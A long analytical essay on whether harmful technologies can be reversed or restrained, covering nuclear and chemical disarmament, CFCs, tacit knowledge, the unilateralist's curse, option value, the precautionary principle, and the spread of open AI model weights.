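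When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and a larger number of short-range ones, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine sent the last of the warheads to Russia in 1996. In return, it received reactor fuel, American money and a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. The transfer reversed the spread of nuclear weapons to a new country, but did not itself destroy any. Because Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022, other governments may conclude that giving up such weapons is dangerous, which would make the next reversal harder to negotiate.

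Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they declared. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last of these, in an American rocket filled with nerve gas, in July 2023. The declarations were not complete. Syria gave up its declared stockpile in 2014, but international investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Chemists still know how to make nerve agents, and many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The stockpiles have mostly stayed destroyed because few armies thought they needed the weapons and because inspectors can visit chemical plants.

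Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are a harder test because so many people used them. A team led by Thomas Midgley developed them as refrigerants in 1928, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and by 2010 almost all production had stopped. People could still have refrigerators because manufacturers had found replacement gases, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

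Anyone can still look up how to make a CFC. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The CFCs already in the air can't be recovered. CFC-12, a common type, lasts about a hundred years on average, so about 61 percent (e^(−50/100)) of what is there today will remain in fifty years.

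Early modern Japan supposedly abandoned guns after learning to make them. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan's rulers then restricted gunsmiths so tightly that warriors went back to the sword for more than two centuries. He hoped this would show that people can choose to give up a weapon.

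Historians of Japan have largely rejected Perrin's account. David Howell showed in 2009 that villagers owned many guns in this period, mainly to protect crops from wild boar and deer, and domains kept guns in their armouries. Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1850s, so armies had little reason to buy more or better ones. When American warships arrived in 1853, gunsmiths quickly increased production. Japan's rulers did license and register guns, so Perrin was right that governments can limit a weapon's use. But the guns and the skill to make them survived, and the restraint lasted only while Japan was at peace.

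People kept the knowledge in all five cases, but they usually came to want the technology less, because the danger had passed or they had found a substitute. An opinion piece in Common Dreams makes the same point about Edward Teller's proposal to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs, which people dropped without having to forget it. These cases are also among the easier ones, since South Africa had only a handful of bombs and the CFC industry had only a few large producers. They are therefore weak evidence about a technology that people still want and anyone can make.

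### Skills that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that even the knowledge of nuclear weapons could decay. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. Physics textbooks will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But if designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, and the designers die without training successors, the next generation would have to reinvent much of that knowledge.

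Their first evidence comes from Los Alamos. By 1943 the physicists there already had a good understanding of the idea behind the bomb. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to bother joining the laboratory, because its work would be easy once others had produced the nuclear material. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a longer version of the argument, reports that the first plan provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

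MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, could not replace human judgement. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that there were a few dozen fully experienced American designers at most, and that the number was falling.

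A pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 gave a small preview of what might happen. Some older designers left, and those who stayed came to trust their calculations more. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affects a weapon, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. More direct support for the argument comes from a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that the weapons agency could no longer make a material it needed to refurbish one type of warhead. The agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who had done the work had left.

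The history of the bomb's spread is weaker evidence. The Soviet Union set out to copy the American bomb using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi see this as a sign that both countries had to learn the skills afresh. But both also had to build an industry to make plutonium, and the Soviet Union had been devastated by war, so the delay does not show how much of the difficulty lay in designing the bomb.

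The main objection is that anyone rebuilding the bomb would start from a better position than its designers did in 1943, and MacKenzie accepts most of this. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which many French, German and Soviet physicists doubted until 1945, and they would know which general approaches had worked. Engineers in civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons have some of the skills needed. Computers and machine tools are also far better now, and someone content with a crude weapon might need much less skill than the designers of a modern arsenal. The American weapons agency did eventually make its missing material again.

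American officials tested part of this objection in the 1960s. In the Nth Country Experiment, described by Nautilus, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to try to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Two of them later said that officials had told them their design would have worked. They never had to produce nuclear material or build anything. The experiment therefore suggests that much of the design work can be done with explicit knowledge, but it hardly tests the practical skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise.

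Losing tacit knowledge would probably slow nuclear rearmament without preventing it. The delay could still matter, because other governments would have more time to notice a weapons programme and respond. MacKenzie thinks losing this knowledge would help most if governments also kept control of uranium and plutonium and persuaded states that they are safer without nuclear weapons.

Some supporters of disarmament want states to keep the knowledge needed to build weapons, so that states without weapons could deter one another by being able to rebuild them, an idea known as virtual deterrence. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, warning that relearning weapon design after a long absence can be terribly hard. States would therefore have to keep training designers, which would preserve the skills whose loss would make disarmament more durable.

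### Collingridge's dilemma

Both nuclear weapons and CFCs had spread widely before most people understood the dangers. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that this is the usual pattern. Early on, a government could easily change a technology but does not know enough about the harm to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

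A technology becomes entrenched and harder to control as companies build factories, workers learn trades, and politicians come to represent both. Collingridge also blamed competition and the large scale and long construction times of some projects.

Sollie argues that this is not a true dilemma. Collingridge's wording supports this, since "costly and slow" does not mean impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares the dilemma with forty years of regulation, finds the tension real and widespread but says history clearly refutes the extreme claim that adequate control is impossible.

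According to the article, governments have done best where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory still emits known pollutants, so regulators can predict the damage without fully understanding the factory. Governments have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where a few expert organisations run the systems and engineers can build in several layers of protection. They have found control hardest where a technology causes harm in an unfamiliar way, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is broad and loosely defined. General-purpose technologies are often broad and loosely defined, and their harms often depend on how people respond.

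Regulators usually start late and then catch up, as they did with exhaust fumes. According to the article, this counts as success only if nature can withstand the delay without a sudden or permanent collapse.

A technology can spread even when experts foresee its harm, as leaded petrol did. In 1921 Thomas Midgley discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Lead was a known poison, workers making the additive died, and in 1925 public health experts warned the American government that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. The government let sales continue, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Better forecasts would not have been enough to prevent this, because the companies had more influence than the experts who had correctly predicted the harm.

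Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can easily correct if they turn out badly, rather than relying on better prediction. For example, a city that needs more electricity could order one huge power station that takes ten years to build, or a series of small ones. If demand grows more slowly than expected, a city that chose small stations can cancel the remaining ones, while a city that chose the huge station would be left with it half-built. The small stations may cost more per unit of power, so the city may pay extra for the ability to change its plans.

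His advice resembles von Neumann's call for many small, correct decisions. It requires less foresight than choosing the best option outright, but people still have to judge which choices they could reverse. CFCs looked harmless partly because they were so stable, and that stability is why they are still in the air. The advice is also hard to follow under competition, since a government that goes slowly to keep its options open may fear that a rival will gain an advantage.

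### How nuclear deterrence became entrenched

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons. In 1945 leading scientists called for international control, but political leaders did not agree that the bomb threatened humanity's survival. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built alliances, armed forces and war plans around the weapons.

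According to the article, nuclear weapons also remain because leaders and citizens alive today receive most of the benefit and leave much of the risk to later generations. Many people believe that the weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year. A president serving four years faces a risk of about 2 percent, which may seem acceptable compared with the immediate danger of giving up the weapons. Each later president faces the same 2 percent and may also keep the weapons, but over a century the risk reaches 39 percent.

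This explains well why disarmament rarely seems urgent, but it depends on some disputed assumptions. If Mueller is right that the great powers would have kept the peace anyway, leaders are mistaken about the benefit, and better evidence might change their minds. The yearly risk may also rise or fall.

Countries have made large cuts even to entrenched weapons. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. But the United States and Russia could make most of these cuts without giving up deterrence, since a few hundred warheads are enough to destroy a country. Giving up the last few hundred would mean replacing the whole system of defence that relies on them, and no government that relies on deterrence has done that.

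### Released AI model weights

The spread of a digital file is especially hard to undo, because anyone who has the file can make a perfect copy for almost nothing. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers calculated during training. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download.

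*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, says that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can often remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities.

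A technology can spread widely even when its developer limits distribution. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but it could not delete those on private computers.

Releasing a model that no one can recall also has benefits. AISI notes that users can run an open-weight model without sending private data to a company, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it because no provider can change or discontinue it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

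Governments could still restrict the scarce chips that the largest models need. But the weights contain much of what the developers learned. Unlike someone who steals a bomb design, who still has to learn how to build the bomb, someone who downloads a model can use it without knowing how to train one. The loss of tacit knowledge would therefore do little to reverse a release.

How long a restriction lasts depends on how soon someone publishes a model of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of overall ability was 8 points. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored about 152, in April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 when it came out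 five months earlier. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the lag for any one model is approximate.

The gap varies with the skill tested. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for cyber abilities.

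If these gaps persist, a company that keeps a dangerous model closed can expect others to publish a similar one within a few months. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare. With early access to the closed model, they could find and fix software weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Four months may be enough to fix some widely used programs, but not nearly enough to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations.

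The lag measures how quickly some companies have published models while they were free to do so, not how long a restriction on every developer would last. If governments stopped all developers from publishing the most capable models, the lag could become much longer, at least until someone leaked or stole one. It could also grow if progress comes in jumps that open developers cannot easily repeat. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open developers will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

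### The unilateralist's curse

When several actors could each release a technology and the release can't be undone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too many harmful releases even if everyone means well, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

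The unilateralist's curse resembles what economists call the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the one person who releases something may be the one who most overestimated its value.

Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one actor releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten actors, each with a 10 percent chance of error, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. With twenty actors it is 88 percent. To reduce the risk for ten actors to 10 percent, each would have to be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

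In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, had one or two dozen wild rabbits brought from England, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and Australians have never got rid of them. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the few governments that knew had kept secret. The American government went to court to stop the article and failed. MacKenzie notes that the case drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

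The 65 percent figure is correct only if the ten actors judge independently. Scientists read the same papers and companies use similar tests, so they often make the same mistakes. If all ten actors always judged alike, the risk would be 10 percent, the same as for one. If they judged alike half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 38 percent. The formula also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. A company that gains customers by publishing a model may do so even if it suspects the overall effect is bad, so a harmful release could be more likely than the formula gives.

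Actors who know about the curse can correct for it without talking to one another. Someone about to act alone can ask why nobody else has done so and require a larger expected benefit before going ahead. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of an initiative and the error in each actor's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. A single actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. This correction works only if the actors know roughly how many others there are and expect them to be equally cautious.

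Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which asks people in such situations to act alone less often, for example by discussing the evidence, adjusting their own estimates or deferring to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, objects that unilateral action has done more good than harm, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support the principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but it is weaker for releases that nobody can reverse, because people could usually ignore a past dissenter's idea once it turned out badly.

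A veto for every actor creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one can block a good release, just as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. In this simple model, a majority vote makes both problems rare. If ten independent actors each have a 10 percent chance of error and a release needs six votes, a harmful release passes about 0.015 percent of the time and a good one about 99.8 percent of the time. But the majority has to be able to stop a member who would release anyway, and with model weights that member may be a company in another country.

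## Arguments for caution before an irreversible spread

Voters who decide on a release by majority still need a reason to approve or refuse it. One reason to refuse a release that nobody can reverse is that people may know more about it later. Economists have worked out when the prospect of learning more justifies waiting. Some philosophers go further and treat ignorance of the distant effects as itself a reason for restraint.

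### The value of waiting to learn

A government that delays flooding a valley can still flood it later, but it can't undo the flooding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this difference gives waiting a value, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same result that year. Economists call this value quasi-option value, or more loosely option value. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more before committing.

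Imagine a technology that nobody can withdraw after its release. Releasing it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period it brings another 10 if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, or a loss of 60 if it is harmful. The expected values are:

- Release now: 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = 6.
- Wait, learn the truth, and release only if the technology is safe: 0.8 × 10 = 8.
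- Wait and learn nothing: 0, because a release in the second period would have an expected value of −4 and so would not go ahead.

The release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since its expected value of 6 is better than nothing. But if waiting reveals whether the technology is harmful, it is worth 8, which is 2 more than releasing now, because it gives up a certain 10 to avoid an expected loss of 12. If people could withdraw a harmful technology before it did damage, releasing it now would be worth 10 + 8 = 18, and they would have no reason to wait.

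Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish quasi-option value from the overall advantage of waiting, with which it is easily confused. Quasi-option value is what the prospect of learning adds to the value of waiting. Here it is 8, the difference between waiting with and without learning, and it is never negative. The overall advantage of waiting over releasing now is only 2, and it can be negative. If the first-period benefit were 15, for example, releasing now would be worth 11 and waiting would still be worth 8. Arrow and Fisher accepted that waiting can be the worse choice, and never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible action.

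People who wait may not learn the truth. If they learn it with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8*q*, which is more than the 6 from releasing now only if *q* is above 0.75. With an even chance of learning, waiting is worth 4, so releasing now is better. The result is also less general than the example suggests. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that when people can choose any amount of an irreversible action, the prospect of better information sometimes justifies doing more of it now.

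### When only use reveals the harm

How likely people are to learn the truth depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished information that research can provide from information that only development can provide. An oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that research could answer most questions about environmental damage.

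The history of chlorofluorocarbons supports the arguments for caution, because Molina and Rowland calculated the danger to the ozone layer before anyone had observed the damage. But they did so forty-six years after the chemicals were invented, so people learned little from the passage of time until someone asked the right question. Laboratory research in 1900 also could not have shown that cars would help create suburbs.

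The American experience with thalidomide shows that the benefit of waiting can depend on evidence from people who did not wait. Frances Kelsey, a drug reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative from 1960 because she wanted better evidence of its safety. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 babies, very few of them American. Kelsey's caution protected Americans, but the decisive evidence came from countries where the drug was already in use. If every country had waited, the evidence would have had to come from animal tests, and researchers at the time rarely looked for such defects in animals.

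*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares planners who can learn about harms with planners who cannot. In this model, an optimist is a planner who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harms | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, but pessimists may adopt a little in order to learn |
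| Research reveals harms without use | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

In Gans's model, if a share *x* of the economy irreversibly adopts a technology, the chance of noticing a harm is also *x*, but a warning can protect only the remaining 1 − *x*. The gain from learning is therefore proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero if either nobody or everybody adopts the technology.

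A small trial may reveal much more than Gans assumes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, points out that a company that only waits keeps its options open but gains no experience, while a pilot project provides experience at limited cost. Governments similarly use regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try new products on a limited scale under supervision. According to *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), governments need such arrangements partly because the firms and scientists who know most about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

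In the earlier example, a government could release the technology to 5 percent of users, who would keep it whatever happens. If this trial has a 90 percent chance of revealing the truth, it is worth about 7.1, compared with 6 for a full release. Waiting without a trial is worth 2.4 if it has only a 30 percent chance of revealing the truth. A trial of any size must have more than a 75 percent chance of revealing the truth to beat a full release, so a small trial that teaches little is a worse choice than releasing the technology to everyone.

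Some technologies do not allow a limited trial. A contagious organism can spread beyond the test site, and anyone who receives the weights of an AI model can copy them. Some harms also take decades to appear, or appear only when a technology is widely used. A town that tried CFC refrigerators for five years would not have detected their effect on the ozone layer.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose capping how much a firm can expand an irreversible technology in each period, and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, the firm gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. If even that firm wants to expand the technology more slowly than the cap allows, society should want the same, so the regulator does not need to know everything the firm knows. The model does not cover how to set the cap in practice, who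 should set it or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave these questions to democratic debate.

### What delay costs

Delaying a beneficial technology can lead to deaths. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020 after a few months of trials, without evidence about their long-term effects. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. Waiting several years for more evidence would have done far more harm than any long-term effects that doctors then had good reason to expect.

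In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a technology that spreads through an economy sector by sector and may turn out to be harmful, with some sectors unable to abandon it. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. This is because a disaster would be worse, and because most of the benefit then lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it.

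The second reason depends on modeling society as a single long-lived household, so the model does not separately count the loss to a patient who dies during the delay and gets none of the later benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If a harmful technology has a 10 percent chance each year of being revealed as harmful, someone who initially puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent should lower it to about 8 percent after ten years with no sign of harm. But if the harm can be discovered only through use, people learn nothing about it from ten years without use.

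Restrictions can also prevent the learning that would justify them. Sandberg observes that bans on recreational drugs sharply reduced scientific research into them, while production and use remained widespread. Bans deter researchers more than smugglers because researchers need funding and usually obey the law. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage work. Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent when their makers faced a possible extension of legal liability.

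Delay can concentrate power, because someone has to enforce it and those who already have the technology may keep it. Established companies have cited public safety to exclude competitors. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Governments have similar motives, and the Soviet Union had reason to suspect that an early agreement to control nuclear weapons would preserve the American monopoly.

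Rivals who do not wait can remove the benefit of waiting. In the earlier example, suppose a rival releases the technology with probability *s* while a government waits. The waiting country then misses the first-period benefit of 10 but still experiences the later consequences, which have an expected value of −4. Even if waiting would otherwise reveal the truth for certain, the expected value of waiting is 8(1 − *s*) − 4*s*, or 8 − 12*s*. This is better than releasing now only if *s* is below about 17 percent.

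But fears about rivals can be wrong, as Szilard and Einstein's fear of a German bomb was. An agreement to wait can also lower *s*, if each side can check on the other. Sandberg finds that restrictions tend to work when the technology requires large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision. They tend to fail for anything small, cheap and in demand. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but code was too easy to move across borders.

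### Jonas and the precautionary principle

The calculations so far require probabilities, which people often lack for distant effects. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule for such cases in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when humanity's future is at stake, people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to one of great benefit.

Jonas argued for caution because modern technology lets people affect the distant future far more than they can foresee it. He also argued that technologies gather momentum, so later generations may be unable to correct an early mistake. He thought people may gamble with what belongs to them but have no right to stake the existence of humanity, however attractive the prize. He saw fear as useful because imagining a loss shows people what they value.

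His rule helps when a technology threatens disaster and doing without it does not, but it is less helpful when disaster is forecast either way. A government considering the Haber-Bosch process in 1909 could have feared the explosives it would make possible, but William Crookes had already warned of hunger without a new source of nitrogen.

Governments have written similar ideas into international declarations as the precautionary principle. A weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A strong version, in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, holds that activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not go ahead while their possible harmful effects are not fully understood. Hardly anyone objects to the weak version,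 since people insure their houses without being certain of a fire, but it does not specify how much precaution a given risk justifies. The strong version gives a definite instruction and receives most of the criticism.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. A regulator that demands more tests of a new drug protects some patients but leaves others untreated. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They pay attention to risks that are new or easy to picture, and feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size.

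Sunstein also pointed out that taking a precaution and forgoing it can both cause irreversible losses. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but a country that builds an expensive power station to avoid emitting it can't get the money back either. This weakens any argument that relies only on one choice being irreversible. It does not make the two losses equal, because a country can usually recover from wasted money but not from extinction. Sunstein supported extra precaution against irreversible and catastrophic harm, provided that people count the costs and risks of the precautions.

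In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson objected to acting on the bare possibility of a catastrophe, because the precaution might also lead to one. Strict limits on carbon emissions, for example, might cause an economic collapse, which might lead to a nuclear war. If bare possibility were enough, the principle would require both imposing the limits and not imposing them. Manson compared this to a well-known problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Someone can just as easily imagine a different god who punishes believers.

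The objection is convincing when people know only that a harm is possible, but less so when they can describe how it would occur and check the details. In 1942, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues could calculate whether he was right because his worry was a specific claim about heat and nuclear reactions, not a vague fear that the bomb would somehow end the world.

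Stephen Gardiner replied to such criticisms in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. He recommends choosing the option with the best worst case if three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they care little about gains beyond the cautious option's guaranteed minimum, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes Manson's invented ones.

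The old proposal to melt the Arctic ice with nuclear bombs meets Gardiner's conditions fairly well, since people could easily do without the benefits and might never have repaired the damage. Synthetic ammonia did not meet them, because doing without it also risked hunger. Most general-purpose technologies fail the second condition, since a society gives up a great deal by refusing something like electricity. The conditions keep the principle from contradicting itself, but with them it provides little guidance on such technologies.

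A very large loss can justify waiting even without a special principle. In the earlier example, if waiting is certain to reveal the truth, it is better than releasing now whenever the probability of harm multiplied by the loss is more than 10. The probability has to be above one in six for a loss of 60, but only above one in 6,000 for a loss of 60,000. But nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 6,000 from one in 60,000 for a technology that does not exist yet, and Gardiner's rule is meant for that situation.

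### Cluelessness and the case for symmetry

Critics of precaution can object, more basically, that ignorance of a technology's distant effects is not by itself a reason to prefer restraint to spread. If nobody can foresee those effects, they could as easily be good as bad, and restraint also has distant effects that nobody can foresee.

In a 2000 article, the philosopher James Lenman described how far such ignorance extends. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The bandit does not know that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action can change who is born later, so its unseen effects may be vastly larger than the visible ones. Lenman concluded that consequences cannot be the main basis for judging actions right or wrong. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) replies that this is too pessimistic,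 because for statistical reasons people can expect some patterns of action to turn out better than others.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees with Lenman that nobody can know which of two actions will turn out better. She argues that distant effects do not fade away, since a person born because of a small delay goes on to affect the world and may have descendants. She also argues that good and bad effects do not cancel out exactly. If an action has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows in proportion to √*n*. With 10,000 such effects, the total is typically a gain or loss of around 100 units.

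People have to choose based on the consequences they can expect. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her might lead to the birth of a dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. These possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness.

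Greaves's solution relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected that principle, and applying it everywhere does lead to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might give red a probability of one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that the principle still works in some cases, such as a coin toss, and that the case of the old lady is one of them. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no such principle is needed, because Lenman gives no good reason to revise the expected value of saving a life.

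Greaves thinks a different kind of case poses a real problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. For example, charities that distribute bednets against malaria save children's lives, which affects the size of later populations. Some arguments suggest that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, and it is unclear how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short reply, argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

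Decisions about major technologies usually involve serious arguments for opposing long-run effects, rather than no reason to expect one effect over another. In 1945, people had serious arguments both that nuclear weapons would deter war and that they would make a future war far more destructive. Giving each a probability of one half because neither was conclusive would have been arbitrary.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose reasonable estimates of the chance that the technology in the earlier example is harmful run from 10 to 30 percent, and that waiting is certain to reveal whether it is. At 10 percent, releasing now is worth 13 and waiting is worth 9; at 30 percent, releasing is worth −1 and waiting is worth 7. Greaves considers a liberal rule, which permits any option unless another is better on every estimate, and a restrictive rule, which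 permits an option only if no other is better on any estimate. Here the liberal rule permits both releasing and waiting, and the restrictive rule permits neither, so cluelessness does not automatically favour caution.

### Whether extinction breaks the symmetry

Defenders of restraint can answer that if a technology could cause extinction, releasing it might do permanent harm, whereas people who hold it back can usually release it later. In Tarsney's model, later events can wipe out most effects of an action, but nothing would bring humanity back. A permanent dictatorship would be similar, because the people living under it could not choose a different future.

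This answer works if people have evidence that spreading the technology is more likely to end in such a catastrophe than restraining it. Physicists could show what hydrogen bombs would do to cities, and no comparable reasoning suggested that having fewer of them would end civilisation. The answer fails for a technology people know nothing about, which might cause extinction but might also prevent it, as a vaccine could in a pandemic or a rocket could by deflecting an asteroid.

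Restraint can become permanent too. A law against a technology can outlast the reasons for it, and the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses in connection with the vulnerable world hypothesis could help a dictatorship last. Sandberg describes a related argument that if safe advanced AI could reduce the other dangers humanity faces, every year without it would prolong them. He notes that people still dispute this argument.

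The trade-off depends on how much risk accumulates during a delay and how much the delay reduces the risk from the technology itself. Suppose that humanity runs a 0.2 percent risk of extinction every year, and that a new technology would end this risk if it worked safely. Delaying it by ten years would add a risk of 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2 percent. The delay would therefore reduce the total risk only if it made the technology at least about 2 percentage points less likely to cause extinction. Ten years of research on a well-understood danger might achieve that, but waiting alone would not.

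So the possibility of extinction adds weight to a danger that people already have some reason to expect, but it is not itself a reason to expect that danger. Reversibility can still favour restraint for someone who cannot say which outcome is more likely, but only if they believe that waiting will bring useful information or better protection, that people will be free to change their minds later, and that waiting is not too dangerous.

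### Changing the order of invention

Besides waiting, people can try to have protection ready before the danger arrives. Bostrom described this approach in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2022, Sandberg, Jonas Sandbrink and three colleagues developed it as advice for governments and others who fund or regulate research. They call it differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Sandberg finds an early example in ancient China, where the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make aggressive war pointless.

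Some protective technologies alter the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, American nuclear weapons had locks that opened only with a code, though the armed forces resented them and were slow to install them properly. Other protective technologies shield people from the danger without altering its source, as vaccines do. Others replace the dangerous technology with something safer, as new refrigerants replaced CFCs.

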